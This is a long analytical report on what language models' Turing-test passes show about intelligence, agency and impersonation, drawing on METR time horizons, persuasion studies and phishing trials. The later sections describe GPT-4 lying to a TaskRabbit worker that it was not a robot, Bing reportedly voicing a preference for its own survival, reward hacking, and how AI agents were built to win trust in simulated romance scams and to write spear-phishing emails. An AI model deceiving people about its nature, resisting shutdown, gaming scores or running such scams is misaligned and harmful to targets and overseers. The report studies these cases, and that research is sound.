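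Metaculus also opened a question about a "difficult" Turing test in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. In October 2025, after GPT-4.5's pass, the question was still open and the forecast was May 2029. The people who wrote it plainly wanted a harder test than five minutes of small talk, and they wrote it when no chatbot could yet pass the easier one.

### Reactions to the passes of 2023–2026

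Marcus had two complaints about GPT-4.5's result. He thought the test was too easy, because a machine that fools many people for a few minutes might not fool a trained judge for hours. He also wrote that he wouldn't care much even if the test were harder, because it measures gullibility. That makes the first complaint almost irrelevant to him, but it matters to anyone who still values the test.

He overstated one point when he wrote that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. The two never competed directly, ELIZA's lead over GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4.5 did better than ELIZA even without a persona.

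Whether people think AI has passed the Turing test depends on which standard they have in mind, as an exchange in an online forum shows. One participant wrote that nobody should claim a pass until a machine had succeeded under tougher conditions, like those in a Metaculus question. Another quoted Turing's forecast, which specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The first participant had not realised that Turing had been so specific, and conceded that AI had probably passed, but still preferred the harder test as a sign of general intelligence. The five-minute standard therefore comes from Turing, but enthusiasts are wrong to treat meeting it as proof of everything people have hoped the Turing test would show.

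Some people had committed themselves to the test before Jones and Bergen claimed a pass. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* argued that passing is good evidence of intelligence, though failing is not good evidence against it. Anyone who agreed should either count GPT-4.5's result as evidence of intelligence or explain what was wrong with the experiment.

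Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had told Communications of the ACM that people took the idea of the Turing test too literally. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she argued that fluent language, like skill at chess, isn't conclusive proof of general intelligence. Her title referred to "our shifting conceptions of intelligence", so she openly accepted that the standard changes, and she attributed the change to what people learn from machines.

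Rahimov and colleagues want to keep the test but make it harder. Besides longer conversations and expert judges, they suggest letting both witnesses use the internet and other AI systems, and having the witnesses build websites or make videos. They set out these conditions before any attempt, which is fair. But they also claim that no machine should ever score above 50%, and that a higher score means the experimenters did something wrong. Under that rule, GPT-4.5's 73% would be evidence of a flawed experiment rather than a success for the machine.

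The experimenters also revised their view of the test. Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that seeing how machines pass the test "forces us to rethink what it measures". He changed his interpretation after reporting a success himself, so he can't have been motivated by a wish to deny machines credit.

### The 2026 comment in *Nature*

In February 2026, by contrast, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Ben Bergen of the Turing tests) and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. In her account for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence: a Turing-test level of basic literacy and adequate conversation, an expert level that includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and a superhuman level that requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues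 say that the best models have reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They blame commercial pressure for some of the higher demands, such as perfect reliability, which no human meets.

The case that skeptics moved the goalposts doesn't rest on a Turing test alone, but several replies accuse enthusiasts of moving them instead. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that enthusiasts have weakened the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition dates from 2007, so they didn't invent a standard after the fact. Their economic evidence, which consists of modest forecasts of productivity growth and the small share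 of firms that profit from AI, is less persuasive because firms can be slow to make good use of a capable system.

Philosophers discussed the *Nature* comment in the replies to a Daily Nous blog post, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but call it anthropocentric when critics demand tasks that need a body. Story objected that their own definition had used humans as the standard. If he is right, they moved the bar within a single article, this time by lowering it. Tim Maudlin repeated the lookup-table argument, which philosophers have used against the Turing test since long before language models. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes a slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but it objects more to the question itself than to the answer.

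Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, proposed a new requirement. He argued that because we know language models work by predicting tokens, we have a sufficient explanation of their behaviour that doesn't mention intelligence. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that a machine's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. Vannacci says this leaves AGI possible in principle. In practice, a machine would qualify only if its builders didn't understand it, which is the attitude Turing described in 1948. People would also fail the test if neuroscientists ever explained the human brain completely.

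Other researchers would prefer to stop comparing machines with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes *The next Turing tests*, an August 2026 article in *Science* whose co-authors object to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. They believe this habit has persisted even though the Turing test is no longer used as a formal benchmark.

### Who changed their position?

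The table compares what people said before the recent results, or before ChatGPT, with what they said later. The later views of Dennett and Hofstadter come from Rapaport's essay.

| Person or group | Earlier position | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 2014: a pass shows how easily people are fooled | 2025: the same | None on the Turing test |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2002: a pass takes two-hour interviews | Bet apparently still open | None known |
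| Dennett | 1985: restricting the questions flatters the program | 2023: friendly conversation is a much weaker test than aggressive probing | None |
| Hofstadter | 1995: people read far too much understanding into programs | 2025: language models do things "very much like thinking" | Towards the machines |
| Jones and Ben Bergen | 2023: a convincing pass needs criteria chosen in advance | 2025–2026: models have passed, but the test increasingly measures humanlikeness | New view of what the test measures |
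| Metaculus | 2022: asked about a "difficult" test | 2025: still open after GPT-4.5's pass | None |

None of these skeptics accepted a short Turing test and then rejected it when GPT-4 or GPT-4.5 did well. Hofstadter, who gave the ELIZA effect its usual definition, has instead become less skeptical. But the table covers only people who had put their views in writing, so it can't show how many others trusted the test until a machine passed it.

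### When is it fair to raise the bar?

A critic has good reason to demand a harder test when a program that clearly lacks intelligence passes the old one. Weintraub's program did so in 1991 by repeating the judges' words back to them, and Goostman did so in 2014 by being evasive. Those results were enough to conclude, before GPT-4, that a few minutes of chat with untrained judges was weak evidence. The critic should then say before the next attempt what would count as success, and choose something that people can do. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules and Marcus's comprehension challenge meet both requirements. Marcus has offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on his challenge.

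Critics who demand a harder test are evading the result if their only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it, or if no result could satisfy them. Vannacci's requirement comes close to this, and so does the claim that a score above 50% must be a mistake. A skeptic who says only that a model "doesn't really understand", without naming anything it should therefore be unable to do, may have a serious philosophical position, but can't present it as a prediction that experiments have confirmed.

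Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by choosing the easiest standard after seeing the results. The organisers of the 2014 event used a 30% threshold, and AI21 Labs compared its two-minute games with a forecast about five-minute ones. Companies also have a financial interest in where the standard is set. In October 2025, according to Scientific American, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition doesn't name a test, so the panel would have to choose one, preferably before OpenAI makes its claim.

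## Does passing show agency, goals or planning?

Agency means pursuing a goal over many steps by planning, acting and adjusting when something goes wrong. A chatbot can pass a Turing test with very little agency, because researchers supply the goal and much of the plan, and the chatbot only has to write one suitable reply at a time. GPT-4 passed as human in about half of its two-party games, but it could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

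AI researchers often use the word "agent" to mean software that observes its surroundings and acts on them in a loop, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives as the usual technical sense. A thermostat fits that description, and so does any chatbot that reads a message and answers it. Calling a chatbot an agent therefore doesn't settle whether it plans anything.

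### What a witness has to do

In the three-party games, the goal came from the prompt. The short version read: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." Jones and Bergen note that without any prompt, a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. So the results give no evidence that any of these models would try to pass as human without being told to. In the persona condition, people had also worked out how to reach the goal and written the character for the model to play.

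The rules left the machine few decisions about when or how to act. The interrogator always sent the first message, and nobody could send two in a row. A typical witness wrote about four replies in a five-minute game and only about 11 in a 15-minute game. Temtsin and colleagues note that a three-party interrogator divides the five minutes between two witnesses, so the machine gets fewer exchanges than in a two-party game.

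The model produced each reply from its prompt and the messages in that game. Nothing in Jones and Bergen's description suggests that it could search the web or use other tools. To avoid contradicting itself, it only had to stay consistent with a short text, because it received the whole conversation again before every reply.

The model also had no memory of earlier games, so a witness that lost started the next game with the same instructions. During the public game, Jones and Bergen read transcripts and rewrote the prompts, making the adjustments after failure that an agent would make for itself. GPT-5.2 did take one planning step in Finland, where it wrote its own persona, but it could not revise that persona after a bad game.

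Short games also hide unreliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would complete 4 steps without an error 96% of the time, but 200 steps only 13% of the time. Mistakes also matter less in conversation, since people often excuse an odd reply, whereas one wrong line can stop a computer program from running.

A Turing test could test agency better if the researchers gave a model only the goal, showed it the verdict after each game and let it rewrite its own prompt. If its win rate rose across a hundred games against new interrogators, the model would have found and improved a plan by itself.

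### A character who wants things

When a model acting as a witness types that it wants to finish the study and get lunch, it is, on Shanahan and colleagues' account, playing a character who wants those things. A language model writes by predicting what comes next, so if the prompt describes a bored young person in a paid study, the model is likely to type what such a person would, including their wishes.

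Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on the details of its character in advance. In their example, a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just generates answers to fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

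The same check would work on a Turing-test witness. The software in the 2024 experiment gave GPT-4 a name and a city, so GPT-4 would probably give the same ones each time. Its answer about what it had for lunch might change whenever someone regenerated it. An interrogator can't regenerate answers, so they can't tell whether the witness planned its life story from the start or made it up during the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues add that a developer could easily change this by letting the model record its choice in hidden notes.

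Their account also covers more alarming remarks, such as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user in early 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Training text contains many characters who fear death and many fictional computers that attack people to protect themselves, so a model can continue such a story without any drive to survive. Shanahan and colleagues warn that these conversations can produce a powerful ELIZA effect and leave vulnerable users open to emotional manipulation.

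Shanahan and colleagues developed the role-play account for base models, which have learned only to predict text. It is weaker as an argument about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which developers trained further to behave in particular ways. Shanahan and colleagues concede that this training may blur the line between the model and the characters it plays, and they cite an experiment in which some training on human ratings made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. The account is also hard to refute, since anyone can redescribe purposeful behavior as the performance of a purposeful character.

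The role-play account matters less in practice once a model can send email or use a bank account, because its character's actions then have real effects. A victim who sends money to a fraudster's account loses it even if the model was only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues accept that in such cases the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a character who does starts to look moot. If agency means planning, acting and correcting course, a system that does these things for hours has it, whether or not it has wishes of its own.

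### How METR measures long tasks

METR gives models work that requires many steps. It connects a model to software that provides tools and runs a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each one six times. METR also estimates how long a human expert needs, usually by paying skilled professionals to try the task, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

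P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the machine can run. METR also excludes long lists of short jobs, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault, so the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. In small talk with a stranger, each step depends much less on the earlier ones.

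### Turing-test scores and time horizons

METR has measured three of the models that Jones and Bergen tested with a persona:

| Model | Turing-test score | 50% time horizon (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% in two-party games (humans 67%) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4o | 77% in two-party games (humans 71%) | About 5 minutes (3 to 10) |
| GPT-5 | 59% in 15-minute three-party games | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
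| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% in 15-minute three-party games | Not in METR's January 2026 results |

In the clearest case, judges called GPT-4o human as often as they did real people, but it had only an even chance of completing tasks that take people about five minutes. GPT-5 and LLaMa scored within four points of each other in the Turing test. If LLaMa could handle software tasks about as long as GPT-4o could, which OpenAI had released two months before LLaMa, then GPT-5 could handle tasks about 40 times as long as LLaMa could.

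The comparison is imperfect because the two teams may have tested different versions of each model. METR gives horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for two versions of GPT-4, so the version probably matters little for that model. It may matter more for GPT-5, since Jones and Bergen used a version that OpenAI labelled for chat. METR also corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, after publishing these horizons.

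The horizons are less precise than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The 61-fold gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore overstates the progress, but GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes is still about seven times the upper end of that range.

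The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same way, so it couldn't explain the gap between them.

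The similar scores of GPT-5 and LLaMa don't prove that conversation and agency are unrelated, either. Each model played about 150 games, so GPT-5's true win rate could have been anywhere from 7 points below LLaMa's to 15 points above it. Also, once judges can't tell a machine from a person, further ability may not affect their verdicts, even though it still helps the machine complete longer tasks.

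Another study suggests why a chat may reveal so little of a model's ability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Without it, GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5, had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people only about three minutes. The questions differed from METR's tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of a modern agent's ability depends on working through many written steps, and a casual reply such as "not much, u?" requires few of them.

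### Agency without conversation

The separation also works in the other direction. A chess engine can't chat at all, but it considers possible moves and replies, chooses the move most likely to lead to a win, and reconsiders when its opponent does something unexpected. The table compares four kinds of system:

| System | Conversation | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Poor, though it passed in 22% of games in the 2024 experiment | None, because it applies fixed rules to what the user types |
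| Chess or Go engine | None | Strong within a game, where it plans and adapts in order to win, but absent elsewhere |
| GPT-4 in chat | Good enough to pass in 54% of two-party games | Little, because it answers one message at a time towards a goal in its prompt |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Probably good, but no large Turing test has measured it | Considerable in software work, weaker where success depends on judgment |

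Skeptics are therefore right that passing is weak evidence of what a machine can do on its own. But it doesn't follow that current systems have little agency, because there are more direct measurements of agency.

### Evidence that does bear on agency

Long-task measurements are the best starting point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 results. In May 2026, METR added a result for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The January task suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest.

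These tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can usually check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Its human experts had not worked on the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

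*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what is worth doing is part of planning, so this weakness limits the agency of current systems.

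Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle in practice. He relies on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where work is messier. If he is right, METR's figures are a poor guide to how long an agent can work usefully in an ordinary job. They would still show large differences between models on the same tasks, which Turing-test scores don't.

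The work AI systems do inside organisations is also evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and concluded that AI had helped roughly double the pace of progress there. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A model can therefore contribute a great deal to a long project while people still choose the project's direction.

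Researchers can also learn about agency by watching how a model uses tools. METR checks its runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The Indian Express reported that AI agents drove several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. Hacking usually takes a series of steps with tools, so these incidents are probably better evidence of agency than a chat transcript.

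### A Turing test for interactive agents

In May 2026, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, proposed a version in which machines imitate and judge each other. To find out whether system A can imitate system B, a copy of B acts as the judge. Its partner is equally likely to be another copy of B or A with instructions to imitate B. If *p*(A, B) is the probability that the judge is right, A passes when:

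*p*(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + *ε*

The number *ε* is a small margin above guessing. Turing's test has the same structure, since the machine imitates humans and humans judge the imitation.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine language models and scored each model by averaging its success rates as imitator and as judge. The resulting ranking matched the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is based on standard benchmarks, except that two pairs of adjacent models swapped places. This is some evidence that an imitation game can track general ability when the judges are capable. The machine judges asked about science, logic, coding or facts in roughly three-fifths of games, far more often than human interrogators do.

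But neither the imitation score nor the judging score matched the benchmarks as well as their average did. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, succeeding 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was a slightly better imitator than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both rank well above it on the benchmarks. So passing as another model was a less reliable sign of ability than the average.

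The test hardly measures agency, despite the paper's title. Mitropolsky and colleagues define an agent as any procedure that exchanges messages in turns and uses randomness, which would include ELIZA with some random choices added. The models had no long task to complete, and none continued a game beyond ten rounds. A capable system could also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as every copy of B storing the same password, which the judge could ask for.

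The format could be adapted so that messages include commands to a computer and their results. The judge could then set a long task and watch its partner carry it out. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that their test could apply beyond human evaluation, but their experiments used only conversation.

### Does deception require a model of the other person?

Passing may still require one ability that matters for agency: maintaining a false belief in someone who is looking for evidence against it. Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem very good at it. He and Bergen also argue that surface tricks alone can't beat real people in a three-party game. On this view, the machine must have some grasp of what the interrogator expects and suspects.

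An example from Shanahan and colleagues shows what such a grasp would involve. A dishonest chatbot is selling a car. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age, and the other knows the age but not the mileage. To deceive both, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. It can't tell both the same story, because the lie that works depends on what each buyer knows.

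A Turing-test witness has an easier job because it tells every interrogator the same lie, that it is human, and a single persona worked on hundreds of strangers. The prompt writers supplied much of the insight into what people expect, and GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without their persona. That is hard to explain if GPT-4.5 had a good model of its interrogators and knew how to use it. Still, it had to work out for itself what kind of answer would satisfy each person.

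The machine-only games give the argument some further support. In one variant, Mitropolsky and colleagues let the imitator talk to a copy of its target beforehand. Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 went from clearly recognisable to essentially indistinguishable, and in a smaller follow-up a single question was enough. Gemini evidently used what it had just learned about Claude. However, the preparation made some other imitations worse, possibly by turning them into caricatures. Copying how a system talks is also easier than tracking what it believes.

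Even a very good understanding of other people would be only one part of agency. A novelist can understand a character's beliefs without trying to change anyone's mind. A system that also had a lasting goal and ways to act could use that understanding to anticipate how people would respond, which would make its plans more effective.

An experiment could separate this understanding from a well-chosen persona by telling interrogators different things about the witness before the game, such as where it claims to live or what job it claims to have. If the model adjusted its lies to what each interrogator revealed they knew, as the car dealer must, its success would be much harder to attribute to slang and a good prompt.

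## Do the results show a capacity for impersonation and social engineering?

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up access, money or information. Many such schemes depend on a stranger seeming to be a real person, and the Turing tests show that a well-prompted language model can do this in a short text chat. Other experiments suggest that models can also win trust, change opinions and get people to click a link or install an app. How much extra harm this causes is much less certain, because researchers cannot ethically defraud participants, and fraud statistics rarely separate the work of machines from that of people.

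### From "judged human" to harm

Jones and Bergen describe their test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. Jones and Bergen name social engineering as one possible use of that ability. For a scam to work this way, five things have to happen:

1. The target doesn't suspect a machine. Turing tests measure this.
2. The target comes to trust the character. This takes experiments that last days, not minutes.
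3. The target accepts what the character says. Persuasion experiments measure this.
4. The target acts on it, for instance by clicking, installing or paying. Phishing trials and small real-money experiments cover the cheaper actions.
5. The whole operation earns more than it costs. The evidence here is price comparisons and interviews with people who have worked in scams.

A high score on the first step is weak evidence of success at the last. If half of the remaining targets dropped out at each of the first four steps, only one in 16 would act. Some schemes also skip steps. A phishing email, for example, has to look genuine, but few recipients ask whether a person or a program wrote it.

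### Judges on guard, with nothing to lose

Judges in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine, and their only task is to detect it. In ordinary conversation, people tend to believe that others are who they claim to be. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore argue that a system that fools suspicious judges would probably pass as human more easily in everyday life. If so, the test scores are a lower bound on how often a machine would go unnoticed there.

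People can be much more likely to detect a machine if they expect one. As an invented example, suppose a machine is four times as likely as a person to write a certain set of messages. A judge in a three-party test starts with even odds, so these messages should make the judge 80% sure that the writer is a machine. Someone who assumes that one in 50 of their chat partners is a machine starts with odds of 1 to 49. The same messages raise the odds to 4 to 49, a probability of about 8%, which is too low to make most people suspicious. The advantage a machine gets from being unexpected shrinks as people get used to meeting bots.

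On the other hand, the judges had nothing to lose from a wrong verdict. They couldn't insist on a video call, look up the witness's employer or ask a friend for a second opinion. Someone about to transfer their savings can do all of these things and has a good reason to. Judges also had to keep talking until the game ended, or at least give a verdict, whereas anyone who feels uneasy about a stranger online can stop replying.

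Both arguments are right, but they apply to different stages of a conversation. The tests probably understate how easily a machine gets through the friendly early part. They don't provide a lower bound for its success once it asks for money, when the target should worry more about the stranger's honesty than about whether the stranger is human.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The most famous case of a language model deceiving a stranger comes from OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4. GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI's description, which the journalist Cox quoted in *Vice*, ends with the worker providing the results.

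*The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page record later released by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test, shows how much of the episode people had arranged. In the prompt, the center told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 had no browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and was fairly forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

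The worker opened the account without asking awkward questions. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this idea with one of their own, which directed GPT-4 back to the worker. The worker asked about robots only after he had solved one puzzle.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, writing in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The published record contains no instruction to do this, although the researchers left out the exact wording of some prompts. The worker sent the answer, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it, and the researcher ended the test there.

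A critical commentary, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, suggests that very few people have read this record. The missing details badly weaken the episode as evidence of planning. They weaken it less as evidence of deception, since GPT-4 did improvise an excuse that a doubtful person accepted. But this was a single conversation, and the person was being paid, hoped for a good review and risked nothing by believing the excuse.

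### A week on WhatsApp

Romance-baiting scams depend on trust that takes much longer to build. Scammers exchange friendly or romantic messages with a target for weeks, then steer the target towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a language-model agent.

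The agent needed more than a persona prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and other software broke them into short bursts, added small typing errors and delayed them by up to several minutes. The agent stored a summary of each day so that it could refer to earlier conversations, and it sent a friendly message if the volunteer had been silent for a while. It posed as a software engineer or social media consultant in India, always of the opposite sex to the volunteer.

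By the end of the week, volunteers trusted the agent significantly more than the human partner and had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Its mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time, did little damage because it apologized for being forgetful.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%, or about ten people against four, which is too few for a firm comparison. Because each volunteer had both partners, the difference would be significant on a standard test only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the agent's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app.

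The human partners also worked at the university and were not criminals. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the result direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. The result shows that an attentive machine can win more trust than moderately trained people who may have had other priorities.

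The most informative result came after the experiment, when the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked out which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret oddities once they know the truth. But the volunteers were answering nearly the same question as judges in a three-party Turing test, and their 91% accuracy is far better than the judges' 41% against GPT-5 after 15 minutes. A week of messages evidently contained plenty of clues. A few volunteers had briefly wondered about them at the time, but nearly all of those had decided that their partner was human. This result is the best available support for the lower-bound argument, because the same people had the same messages and the main change was that they now knew to look for a machine.

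### Persuasion doesn't require passing as human

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

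| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points afterwards.

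The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then exactly matched the coached debaters. It normally wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, this number was closely correlated with how far people changed their minds.

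Slowing the AI down raised participants' ratings of its human-likeness by 7.5 points but reduced its effect on their opinions by 4.2 points. A persona that types very short messages in lower case is good at passing a Turing test but may be bad at persuading people. So a model's win rate on the test doesn't predict how persuasive it will be, and a model that fails could still change many people's opinions.

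Hackenburg and colleagues also tested real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. That difference is large, but giving part of a £1 bonus to a famous charity is a much easier decision than sending savings to a stranger.

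Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about elections, where voters may forget a single chat by polling day, than about fraud, where a scammer only needs the target to believe the story until the payment goes through.

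### Phishing and the price of an attempt

A phishing trial can measure an action that real attackers want. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people around universities who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". Their software searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

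| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could have been anywhere from roughly 35% to 70%. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. An expert who spent half an hour on every target might have done better, but the AI makes that work unnecessary. After the click, an attack usually still needs the victim to enter a password.

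The evidence on phishing by text message is even thinner. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) was a pilot study with 25 targets, and it noted that little was known about whether people can tell AI-written phishing texts from human-written ones.

A machine doesn't need to be a better con artist than a human to make fraud worse. It can just be cheaper. If an attacker contacts *N* people at a cost of *c* each, succeeds with a share *p* of them, takes an average of *L* from each victim and spends *F* on setting up, the profit is:

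*N* × (*pL* − *c*) − *F*

Ignoring the set-up cost, an attack is profitable when its success rate, *p*, is greater than *c*/*L*, the cost per target divided by the average loss per victim. If victims lose $500 on average and each target costs $5 to work on, the attacker must succeed with more than 1% of targets. If the cost falls to five cents, the threshold drops to one in 10,000, and the attacker can profitably pursue people who were previously not worth the trouble. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large groups of targets, if attackers recover the cost of building the software.

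Long conversations cost more to automate because a model has to process its instructions and the earlier messages again before each reply. The system that Wellyanto and colleagues built to imitate one of its creators cost 3.9 cents per reply, or at least 55 cents for a ten-minute chat with 14 replies. A scam that lasts weeks needs hundreds of replies.

People who have worked in romance-baiting operations confirm that price matters. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of them, mostly trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. But none described a scam that ran without people. They said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and that senior staff always handled the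 final stage, when the victim hands over money.

In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the earlier work of finding targets and gaining their trust. Language models do this part well, so falling prices could change these operations quickly. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers found interviewees through charities and personal contacts, so the findings can't show how common full automation is now.

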